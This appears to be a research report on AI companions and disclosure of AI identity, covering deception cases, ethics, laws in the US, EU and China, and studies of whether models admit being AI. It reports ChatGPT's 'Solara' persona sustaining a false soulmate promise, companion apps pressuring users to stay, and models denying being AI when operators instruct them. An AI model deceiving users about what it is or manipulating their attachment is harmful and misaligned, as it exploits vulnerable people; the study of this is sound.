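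The ratio of benefit to harm is probably too high. Popular posts in a forum that supports AI relationships are likely to be happy ones, and members harmed by their relationships might leave. A language model also sorted the posts, and when the researchers repeated the task with another model, the two agreed only moderately.

The forum is better evidence that people can love an AI while knowing what it is. One member regularly asked her companion, Wren, about the code and probabilities behind his answers, and found that this openness kept her grounded and strengthened her feelings. More posts described relationships that grew by accident (10.2%), often out of practical tasks, than relationships people had sought (6.5%). These members became attached gradually, as Graham did, but could take the AI's nature into account throughout.

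Researchers don't yet know why the same technology comforts one user and harms another. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who had romantic relationships with AI. They concluded that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. If so, the relationship would be neither good nor bad in general, and an average across users would hide large effects in both directions. Thirty interviews can only suggest this explanation, not test it.

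### The soulmate on the beach

ChatGPT deceived the screenwriter Micky Small even though she knew it was an AI. In the spring of 2025, while she was writing, it told her it had been with her through many lifetimes. She told Bond she had not asked for role-play. She was sceptical and repeatedly asked whether its claims were real, but the chatbot, which called itself Solara, never retracted them. Soon she was talking to it for at least ten hours a day.

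Solara promised Small a soulmate she had known in 87 previous lives. It said they would meet on a beach near Santa Barbara just before sunset on 27 April. Small waited there in a black dress and velvet shawl until after dark. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT stopped writing as Solara and apologised for leading her to expect a real event. Then it resumed the persona and said the soulmate wasn't ready. It told her to go to a Los Angeles bookshop at 3:14 p.m. on 24 May, and again nobody came.

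Small's experience belongs with the declared companions in the table, but it involved plenty of deception, about another person rather than about the chatbot's own nature. She already knew ChatGPT was an AI, so a notice saying so would have added nothing. A plain statement that it could not arrange a meeting with anyone might have spared her both journeys. The chatbot's apology on the first evening amounted to such a statement, but the chatbot withdrew it almost at once.

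Small's distress also can't be attributed to the lie alone. She lost the soulmate she had been promised, but also a companion and a sense of purpose. She now moderates a support forum for people with similar experiences, and tells them that their emotions were real even if the events were not. She still uses chatbots, and orders them back into "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in.

### The lover who was a police officer

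The nearest parallel to a carefully managed false partner that involves deception but no AI comes from the British police. Kate Wilson, an environmental activist, moved to Nottingham in October 2003 and soon began a relationship with a man she knew as Mark Stone. He was Mark Kennedy, a married undercover officer sent to infiltrate a social centre used by activists. The sexual relationship ended in February 2005, when she moved to Barcelona, but they stayed close until she learned who he was in October 2010.

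*Wilson v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2021) records that discovering Kennedy was an undercover officer turned Wilson's life upside down, and that she felt cynically used and sexually violated. Her distress grew when Kennedy gave a newspaper interview and when she learned that other undercover officers had been in her life since 1998. The romance had ended more than five years before the discovery, so her distress came largely from what she had learned about the past rather than from the loss of a lover.

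The police conceded that deceiving her into a long intimate relationship was inhuman and degrading treatment and grossly violated her private life. They also accepted that the officer responsible for Kennedy had failed to supervise him. The tribunal also found that the police had discriminated against women, according to Human Rights Pulse's *UK Police Discriminated Against Women When Deploying Undercover Officers*. The tribunal's *Remedy Order* of January 2022 records that the police had agreed to pay her about £226,000.

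Kennedy had sexual relationships with as many as ten women besides Wilson during his deployment, and one of them, known as Lisa, was with him for six years before she found a passport in his real name, according to Police Professional's *Activist deceived into relationship with undercover officer wins tribunal case*. The wider scandal involves 139 undercover officers over more than four decades. In August 2026, prosecutors were considering evidence against twelve former officers, International Business Times UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026) reports.

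These cases show that a grave wrong can occur even when a real person with real feelings is involved throughout. Anyone who thinks Graham's only problem is the lack of a human at the other end has to explain why being a real person did nothing to excuse Kennedy. But the cases don't establish that a concealed AI is equally serious. Kennedy had sex with Wilson under a false identity and had the state's resources behind him, whereas Tessa's operator had no physical intimacy with Graham and no official power.

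### Wronged, worse off, exploited

People who say they were harmed may mean that they were wronged, made worse off or exploited, and these are different complaints. A burglar who enters a house, finds nothing to steal and leaves no trace wrongs the owner without making the owner worse off. A boyfriend whose girlfriend honestly ends their relationship may be much worse off without having been wronged. Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of their need or weakness, which can happen even when they gain overall, as when a thirsty traveller pays a fortune for water.

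Small was plainly worse off after the beach. It is less clear that anyone wronged her, because no one at OpenAI had planned the lie, whereas Graham's operator planned everything. The complaint against OpenAI would be that it was careless.

Three variations on Graham's story help test the arguments about these complaints. In the first, he misses the news report and never learns the truth. In the second, he learns the truth but doesn't mind. In the third, he is upset, but the app was free, so he lost no money.

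### If Graham never found out

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone in its tank would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with a reality that people have not manufactured. If he is right, something matters besides how life feels from the inside.

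If Graham never finds out, he has spent nine weeks in something like Nozick's experience machine, without having chosen to enter it. On the view that only experience matters, the deception itself did him no harm. He enjoyed her company and was a little puzzled when she stopped writing. Even on that view he may have lost something, since he could have spent those evenings getting to know a real woman. On Nozick's view he is also worse off because he wanted a particular person to know about his wife, and the person he thought he was telling did not exist.

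Thomas Nagel, in his essay *Death* (1970), gives a reason to side with Nozick. We are unhappy to discover a betrayal because we think it is bad to be betrayed. It would be odd to hold that betrayal is bad only because finding out is unpleasant, since there would then be nothing for us to be unhappy about when we found out.

Opponents reply that people may refuse the machine because they dislike change. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and to say whether they wished to leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, nearly half chose to stay. Graham is in that position in the ninth week, and some people like him may prefer to go on writing to Tessa. Their choice would show that they value what they have, but not that being misled into it did them no harm.

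The version of Graham who doesn't mind is a harder case for Nozick's supporters. If he never much cared whether Tessa was a person, it seems presumptuous to insist that his life went badly because she wasn't. But he may instead have cared, lost what he wanted and recovered well. We can't tell which is true from his calm today, and people who say afterwards that they never minded may be protecting their pride.

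### Deal-breakers

Another argument concerns what Graham agreed to. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Tom Dougherty argues that consent covers only what a person is willing to do. A deal-breaker is a feature that would make someone unwilling to go ahead if they knew of it, so anyone who hides one from a sexual partner has sex without that partner's valid consent. Dougherty considers this a serious wrong whatever the deal-breaker is, and whether or not the truth comes out.

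The police came close to this reasoning in Wilson's case when they accepted that Kennedy had grossly interfered with her sexual autonomy by using a false identity to gain her consent. On this view, he wronged her when the relationship began in 2003, not when she discovered his identity in 2010. Lisa likewise had grounds for the same complaint throughout the six years when she suspected nothing.

Critics find the view too severe, because it seems to treat a lie about one's age or job as the same kind of wrong as Kennedy's. It also needs adapting to fit Graham, who only exchanged messages. He did consent to let Tessa into his private life, and a user who sends intimate photographs consents to something closer to sex, Dougherty's subject. If Tessa's not being human was a deal-breaker for Graham, he never agreed to confide in the actual recipient of his messages. This wrong has the same structure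 but is less serious, because a confidence is usually less intimate than sex.

On this argument, the Graham who never finds out and the Graham who lost no money are both wronged, because neither would have gone ahead if he had known. The Graham who truly wouldn't have cared has no complaint of this kind, since his consent covered an AI as well. The operator deserves little credit for that, because it did not know which users would mind and arranged things so that none of them could tell it.

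### Which lie?

John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), sorts robot deception by what the false signal is about. It may be about the outside world, as when ChatGPT promised Small a soulmate on a beach. It may suggest an ability or feeling the robot lacks, which Danaher calls superficial state deception. Or it may hide something the robot does have, such as a camera that keeps recording when the robot's eyes are closed.

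Danaher worries little about robots that seem to have feelings. We judge other people's feelings by how they behave, and if a robot consistently behaves like a friend, he thinks we may have no better reason to deny that it is one than we would with a person. He considers hidden abilities much more serious and compares them to betrayal, because they turn an apparent friend into something that serves another purpose.

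Tessa does not fit neatly into this scheme, because Danaher was writing about machines that people can see are machines. Her claim to be divorced was a false claim about the world. When she wrote that she had missed him, she suggested a feeling that she probably lacked, but a companion declared to be an AI does the same. She also concealed her instructions to move him through planned stages while the app charged for messages. On Danaher's account, this concealment is the most serious of the three deceptions, and it would be wrong even if her affection were somehow real. Kennedy's case supports this, because he was there to report on Wilson's friends, whatever he felt for her.

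The scheme also explains why a companion can betray even someone who knows it is an AI. The user may not know that its maker designed it to keep them talking. Telling Graham in the first week that Tessa was software would have corrected his beliefs about what she was, but not about her purpose.

### Can software care back?

Some people would say that the relationship was empty whether or not anyone lied about it. Pang and colleagues cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who argues that chatbots simulate care but cannot truly return it because they lack consciousness. On this view, love takes two people, and Graham was the only one in the relationship. His care was also wasted, because the back pain he worried about Tessa having did not exist.

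The experiment with Sam provides some evidence for this view. Ruo-Ning Li, who led it, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that being unable to give it may explain why the chatbot failed to reduce loneliness. The students reciprocated more often with a person than with Sam. But the researchers did not vary whether people could give support, so the experiment did not test this explanation, which was proposed after the result.

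Many users of declared companions feel they are giving something. De Freitas argues that companions that express needs of their own bring out people's urge to look after others. Turkle could answer that this makes things worse, since no one benefits from the user's care. Pang and colleagues also mention research that finds a limited kind of reciprocity, because what users write shapes how the AI responds, though having that influence falls well short of being loved. The argument from reciprocity depends on the assumption that Tessa had no feelings, and whether any AI could have them is disputed.

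If Turkle is right, someone who knows their companion is an AI lacks the same thing that Graham lacked. The deception did not create this lack, but it prevented him from deciding whether he could live with it. Vera, who fell in love with a customised version of Claude, was able to decide. Turkle's argument therefore explains what Graham missed better than what the operator did wrong. A partner's ability to care is also not enough, since Kennedy had it.

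### What the comfort was worth

The opposite view holds that support is real if it is felt. Graham slept better after telling someone about his wife, and learning later that he had told an AI doesn't change that. Users who credit an AI with getting them through a crisis are describing a change in their own lives, which doesn't depend on what the AI is.

This is a good reason not to tell Graham that the nine weeks were worthless. It supports the Graham who doesn't mind, and it suggests that the one who never finds out may have gained on balance. But it is a poor defence of the operator, just as patients feeling better would be a poor defence of a doctor who secretly gave them a pleasant drug. Companions declared to be AI also comfort people, so the comfort did not require a false identity. An AI label does make people feel somewhat less heard, so concealment may have added some comfort, but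 Graham was entitled to weigh that against the truth, and the operator decided for him.

### Exploitation without a loss or a lie

Refunds cannot settle the matter, because the Graham who paid nothing could still suffer the emotional half of the "double hit", like the romance-fraud victims who lost no money. He has also been wronged if Tessa not being human would have been a deal-breaker. Whether he has been exploited depends on what the operator gained, which need not be his money. A free app might profit from his attention, or use his affection to make the service look lively to paying members. Kennedy, similarly, wanted information from Wilson, not money.

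When the app does charge, its operator exploits Graham even if he enjoys every evening and never learns the truth. It takes advantage of a lonely man's need for closeness, which it has deliberately deepened, by charging him a few more credits for each step towards it. Chatfishing often isn't exploitative. A shy man who lets ChatGPT improve his messages may wrong the woman who receives them, but he isn't exploiting her if he hopes for a relationship that would be good for both of them.

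Companions that are openly AI can also exploit people. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described the companion grabbing the user's wrist. In tests on the general population, such tactics kept people talking longer. De Freitas expects the tactics to work best on users who are already attached, because they would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them, but this has not been tested. The users of these apps knew they were talking to an AI, so telling them again would not have removed the pressure to stay.

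## What does the law require AI services to disclose?

Several governments now require some services to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Depending on the law, the duty begins when a user asks, when contact starts, after a fixed time, or when a reasonable person would mistake the machine for a human. With such a notice, Graham would have learned in the first week that his partner was an AI, though a notice would not stop a companion openly presented as AI from begging its user to stay.

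### When the user asks

Utah's general rule gives Graham the least protection. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Graham's request for a video call would not qualify. One volunteer in the week-long experiment by Gressel's team asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer, which probably would.

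A duty to disclose only when asked helps people who already suspect something, so an operator can avoid disclosing if its AI is convincing enough that no one asks. Utah is stricter in a few settings. People in regulated occupations must prominently disclose high-risk AI interactions without being asked, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utahs 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI before a person first uses them and again when the person returns after a week away. The Utah Legislature's *Safe harbor* (2026) also protects a business from enforcement if its AI clearly discloses that it is AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. This gives businesses a reason to disclose unprompted in ordinary commerce, where Utah does not require it.

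### At the start of contact

Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the operator of an AI companion must tell the user, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human, even if no one asks or is confused. The operator must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

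*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts customer service, research or efficiency tools, and systems a business uses internally. Tessa remembered to ask how the dog's operation had gone, and talked with Graham for weeks about his wife. A dating app with invented members can therefore fall under the law even if it never calls them companions.

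In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name, including foreign companies that serve the EU. The main exception is for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Tessa's operator could hardly argue that she was obviously an AI, because the app made money only as long as users did not realise it.

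The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 50, and the Commission began consulting on them in September 2025. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The Commission had proposed delaying Article 50's requirement for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but not the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

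China's rules on human-like interactive AI took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required these services to state prominently that the user was dealing with an AI, and to show pop-up reminders at first use, at each new login and when the user showed signs of excessive dependence. They also had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Under the draft, regulators could suspend the service of a provider that refused to correct a breach. Dependence is an unusual trigger because the provider has to monitor how attached each user is becoming, and an exploitative operator would want the same information.

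### Every three hours

Most of the US companion chatbot laws passed in 2026 require timed reminders that the chatbot is not human. Twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws that year by June, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island, like New York, require a reminder every three hours for all users. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and hourly for minors. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) also puts Georgia in this group, but MultiState lists only its three-hour rule. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require timed reminders only for minors, although adults must also be told that the chatbot is not human. Hawaii has since joined them with hourly reminders for minors. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

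Most of these laws exempt customer service, business software, virtual assistants and characters in video games. Connecticut's law took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

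The three-hour reminder suits heavy users of declared AI companions better than it suits Graham. He wrote to Tessa in the evenings and seldom for three hours without a break, so he might never have seen a reminder in nine weeks. Thongbue Wongbandue's short conversation with Big sis Billie might not have triggered one either. Micky Small would have seen at least three a day, though she already knew she was talking to an AI. Someone who believes the partner is human depends almost entirely on the notice at the start.

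### When people would be misled

California's bot law, SB 1001, predates today's chatbots. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids anyone from using a bot, meaning an automated online account, with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure removes liability. A free chatbot that lets a man believe it is a woman does not break this law if it isn't trying to sell him something or influence his vote. New Jersey has a broader chatbot law that is likewise not aimed at companions, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). AB 410, a bill to rewrite California's law, stalled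 in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

A seller can break Maine's law without intending to mislead customers. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human, unless there is a clear notice that they are not. The wording closely resembles that of a model law from the consumer group Public Citizen. The model law would make the practice illegal even if it had not misled or harmed anyone.

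California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to give clear and conspicuous notice that it is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service or business tasks, video-game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

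A reasonable-person test poorly represents the people most easily deceived. Meta had labelled Billie as an AI, and Wongbandue's daughter saw at once that it was one, but Wongbandue, in his confusion, believed Billie anyway. A company in that position could argue that no reasonable person would have been misled and that it therefore owed no further notice. New York's rule avoids this dispute by requiring the notice for everyone.

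SB 243 also does not forbid a chatbot from contradicting the notice. California's SB 1119 will soon require operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, or from simulating romantic interest (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). They will also have to give notices that a child can understand and repeat them during long sessions. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must extend these protections to everyone, so some adults will benefit. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

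The new duties begin on 1 July 2027, but SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's three-hour reminders for known minors and sets no delayed date for that deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so for the first half of 2027, children in California may have only the reasonable-person notice that adults have.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, under the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*, while California's law lets an injured user sue.

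| Law | Who must disclose | Penalty or damages | Who can act | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot deceptively to sell or to influence a vote | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under general unfair-competition law | Public prosecutors; people who lost money can seek its return | 1 July 2019 |
| Utah, general rule | Businesses in consumer transactions | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation | State consumer protection division | 7 May 2025 |
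| Maine | Anyone trading with consumers | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation | Attorney general; consumers who lost money or property | September 2025 |
| New York | Operators of AI companions, including individuals | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general | 5 November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Anyone the violation injures | 1 January 2026 |
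| California SB 1119 | Operators that admit children | Up to $5,000 per child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Main duties from 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |

### Laws that never mention AI

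An operator that hides that a partner is an AI may break consumer protection laws much older than any law on AI. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which include a false statement or an omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Whether a dating-site member exists affects those choices, and the FTC brought cases over fake profiles against JDI Dating and Ashley Madison without relying on a law about AI. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, but they can sue under many state consumer laws. Utah law does not allow a business to defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

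The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits Graham's case even more closely. Under it, a trader posing as a consumer is always unfair. A company that writes to him as a fellow member looking for love is doing almost exactly this.

To prove fraud, a prosecutor or claimant must generally show that someone used a deliberate falsehood to obtain money or property. US wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Romance-baiting clearly meets the definition of fraud, and an app that sells message credits through invented women may meet it too. An app that takes only Graham's time and affection probably doesn't, even if he feels terrible afterwards.

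Some states also regulate dating services directly. Vermont requires an online dating service that bans a member as a likely fraudster to warn the people who exchanged messages with that member. This is a rare legal duty to tell people after a relationship may have formed. But it is designed for fraud by outsiders. An operator that runs a false profile itself would have to warn users only if it banned that profile.

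### An artificial dating profile

Tessa's operator would face disclosure duties in most of these places. It used an automated account to sell credits, so California's bot law and Maine's law on trade both apply. Tessa also fits California's and New York's definitions of a companion, and the app made no disclosure. Only Utah's general rule would not have required one, because Graham never asked whether Tessa was an AI.

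The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If a New York court treated the Chinese studio's entire network as one violation, the penalty for two weeks would be at most $210,000, or less than $9 for each of the 25,000 users Anthropic counted nationwide. Under SB 243, one violation per user would mean at least $1,000 for every Californian who sued successfully. SB 243 does not specify whether a violation is a missing notice, a persona or a message.

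Graham would still need someone to sue, and Anthropic did not publish the studio's name. Even if he learned it, an American judgment is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the country. He might sue the app store instead, since SB 243 binds anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform "available to a user in the state", but that reading is a stretch, and a court would have to decide whether distributing an app is enough. When a paid worker tapped one of three suggested replies, a person had acted, so her account may not count as automated under the bot law even if software wrote every word.

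These AI statutes also require a service to notify people only while they are using it, not to contact someone who was deceived and has since left.

### A creator's AI chatter

A fully automated chatter on a creator's page is legally similar to Tessa. It poses as a person to sell pictures and videos, and it remembers what subscribers confide. Both companion laws exempt systems used only for customer service. The agency might claim that exception, but a chatter that flirts with a man about the boss he hates is not being used only for customer service.

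New York's law is easier to apply here than California's SB 243. New York's law covers anyone who operates an AI companion, which could include both the agency and the creator. SB 243 covers anyone who provides a platform on which users can engage with companion chatbots. The agency could argue that OnlyFans runs the platform, and OnlyFans could argue that it supplies no chatbot.

Most of the AI disclosure duties don't apply if an employee reads each AI-written draft and presses send. The subscriber is writing to a human, as he believes, and none of the disclosure laws covers his mistake about which human it is. He would have to rely on ordinary consumer or contract law, under which subscribers have so far had little success against OnlyFans.

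### A boyfriend who pastes in AI text

A man who copies ChatGPT's replies into his messages owes his girlfriend no notice under any of these laws. He is not selling anything, and his account isn't a bot because he sends the messages himself. She has no contact with the chatbot, so she isn't its user. Article 50 of the AI Act requires ChatGPT's provider to inform the person who interacts with the chatbot, but that is the boyfriend, who already knows. The Act's duties on people who deploy AI also don't apply to purely personal use.

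The answer might change if he let an agent court her on its own, as the journalist Eli Tan did with dating matches. New York's definition of an operator includes private individuals, and an agent that remembered her troubles and asked about them could count as an AI companion. But the law protects people who "use" a companion for personal purposes, and someone who doesn't know the companion exists may not count as using it.

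There are good reasons not to legally require disclosure from people who use AI to write their own messages. Enforcing such a requirement would mean inspecting private messages, and it would burden people who use AI because of a disability or a second language. These reasons are weaker for dating companies that sell suggested lines, because the companies know when a member sends one. Maine's and California's rules still don't require them to label it, because the recipient is dealing with a human.

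### What Congress has proposed

No federal law on AI companions was in place by September 2026. According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, the House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require a notice to all users every three hours that a chatbot is not human. Two Senate bills, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, had passed committee. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced another children's safety bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

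A separate Senate draft could matter more to Graham than any of these because it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but neither would substitute for a notice. If Congress displaced New York's rule without replacing it, an adult there could lose the right to be told at the first message that a companion is artificial. The effect would depend on the final wording and on whether general consumer law survived.

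Companies have reason to prefer one national rule. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. But Ambrose favours transparency, and companies could use a notice that meets New York's requirements everywhere. Companies have also tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). Since people fall in love with general assistants as well as companion apps, exempting products based on their stated purpose could leave many relationships uncovered.

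### Objections to compulsory notices

In the United States, disclosure laws face the constitutional objection that the government may not force people to speak. The Supreme Court has been more lenient about commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer* (1985), it allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it blocked notices that California required from pregnancy centres, partly because the state had not shown that one of the notices addressed a real harm.

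A required notice such as "You are not communicating with a human" stands a good chance under *Zauderer* when a company is selling something, because it is short, factual and closely tied to preventing deception. The free-speech objection is stronger for a novelist who runs a fictional character's account, or for a private person who writes with AI. California's bot law largely avoids such cases because it applies only to bots used with intent to deceive people in order to influence a sale or a vote. The more broadly a law defines a companion, the less it can rely on the leniency courts show toward rules on commercial speech.

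Another objection is that people stop noticing warnings they see constantly, and that reminders may distress isolated users who already know they are talking to an AI. This is a stronger argument against the three-hour timer than against disclosure itself, since a notice at the first message takes only a few seconds to read. A reasonable-person test would spare users who already know even that notice, but the operator would make the first judgment about who might be misled, and it may profit from getting that judgment wrong.

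New York's penalty of $15,000 a day will not deter a syndicate that already risks prison for fraud, and a compound in Myanmar is unlikely to tell its victims that they are talking to an AI. But the studio behind the fake dating apps operated more openly, distributing them through Apple and Google and taking payments from users. A clear disclosure duty gives Apple and Google a simple reason to reject an app without having to prove intent to defraud. It also changes the behaviour of lawful businesses, such as the company in the sales-call experiment, which would lose most of its chatbot's sales if it disclosed voluntarily.

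### Enforcement so far

When New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an open letter reminding AI companies of their duties, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). The letter imposed no penalty, and the clearest examples of enforcement against invented partners are still the FTC's older cases, which relied on general consumer law and concerned much cruder software.

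Under SB 243, only an injured user can bring a private lawsuit, and people who still believe their partner is human don't know they have a claim. Higher damages would not solve this problem. Regulators also have trouble detecting violations, because a conversation with an AI persona looks like a conversation with a person. In the case of the fake dating apps, the best evidence of who wrote the messages was in the records of Anthropic, whose model had written them.

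## Do AI models say what they are, and should they do so unasked?

Tessa's operator had a strong incentive to ignore a legal duty to disclose, but the model that wrote her messages could in principle have told Graham that he was talking to an AI. Whether it would have done so depends on how its developer trained it and how the operator instructed it.

The weakest standard is that a model must not deny being an AI, which it can meet by changing the subject. A stricter standard requires it to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks, and a still stricter one requires it to tell people who have not asked. If Graham had asked Tessa whether she was real and the model had replied by asking about his dog, it would have met only the weakest standard.

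### What developers' rules require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from creating fake personas to convince people that they are interacting with a human. It exempts clearly disclosed fiction, parody and satire. Any business with a public-facing chatbot must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. These rules require unprompted disclosure and prohibit an operation like Tessa's. But they apply to the business, not the model, and a business can comply with an interface label that isn't included in the model's input.

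The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, made honesty towards users and third parties the default (OpenAI, 2025). Its definition of lying included deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth. Graham, who believed Tessa was a woman, clearly lacked such information. However, an operator's explicit instructions could override the default.

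In one example in the document, a business wants to hide that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot. This reply hides the model but discloses that Fred is a machine, so the example doesn't settle what a model should do when an operator orders it to pass as human. OpenAI added that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies, which leaves OpenAI to deal with the operator afterwards.

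A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering all the Model Spec's rules for text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were simple and everyday, and many had nothing to do with honesty, so the scores don't show how often a model told to play a 51-year-old woman would admit to being an AI.

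Companion services have relied on labels. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Character.AI's chat page from January 2026, which has a line in small type stating that the character is an AI. Gausen and colleagues suggest that the small type may be deliberate, because it keeps the experience immersive while technically meeting transparency requirements. Meta's 2025 chatbot rules did not bar characters from claiming to be real, so its character Big sis Billie apparently broke none of them by telling Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real, despite the label above their conversation.

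### What models do when people ask

In early 2025, users could not rely on a model to admit it was an AI if an operator had told it to lie. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with the instructions for the human persona from its week-long experiment. The researchers asked each model five questions, 20 times each, in separate sessions. Some questions were only about whether the partner was a bot, while others added that such deception was unethical or made the user uncomfortable. The models did not admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers. With no admissions in 100 attempts per model, each model's true rate of admission on those questions was probably below about 3%.

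A model may conceal that it is an AI even when it hasn't been told to lie. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models whether they were AI, using 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of instructions. Most models nearly always disclosed that they were AI when their instructions described a helpful assistant. Giving the model a woman's name and age was enough to bring the disclosure rate below 50% for most of them.

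*RealityTest* (2026), a larger study from the UK's AI Security Institute, used questions from 784 people in 49 countries instead of questions made up by researchers. It put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, which played roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion under instructions that did not mention disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of answers, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66%. GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of answers and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. Google's models were among the lowest. Evasive answers also counted as failures, so a low rate does not mean that a model usually lied.

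The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation between text answers (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time with some wordings. A user who asks once and gets a vague answer has therefore learned very little. Models also disclosed less often in scenarios involving scams, dating or fake social media accounts, where a false belief could do the most harm, than in customer service.

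Both studies then changed the instructions and measured how often models disclosed when someone asked directly:

| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, the best text and speech models |
|---|---|---|
| No character to play | Nearly 100% for most models | 75% to 91% |
| A role or character | Below 50% for most models | 52% to 78% |
| A role, with an order to stay in it | Lower | Lower |
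| An order not to admit being an AI | Below 1.5% | 3% to 27% |

Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5% when the researchers added a single sentence forbidding disclosure. Gausen and colleagues tried to counteract such orders by starting the instructions with a requirement to disclose when asked, but the rate stayed below 25%. An operator can thus stop most models from disclosing that they are AI with almost no effort or skill.

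Most of these tests look only at a model's first reply, but Graham would have been asking after weeks of conversation. *RealityTest* added up to 20 earlier turns and found no consistent effect on disclosure. The same model could become much more or much less likely to disclose, depending on the conversation's topic.

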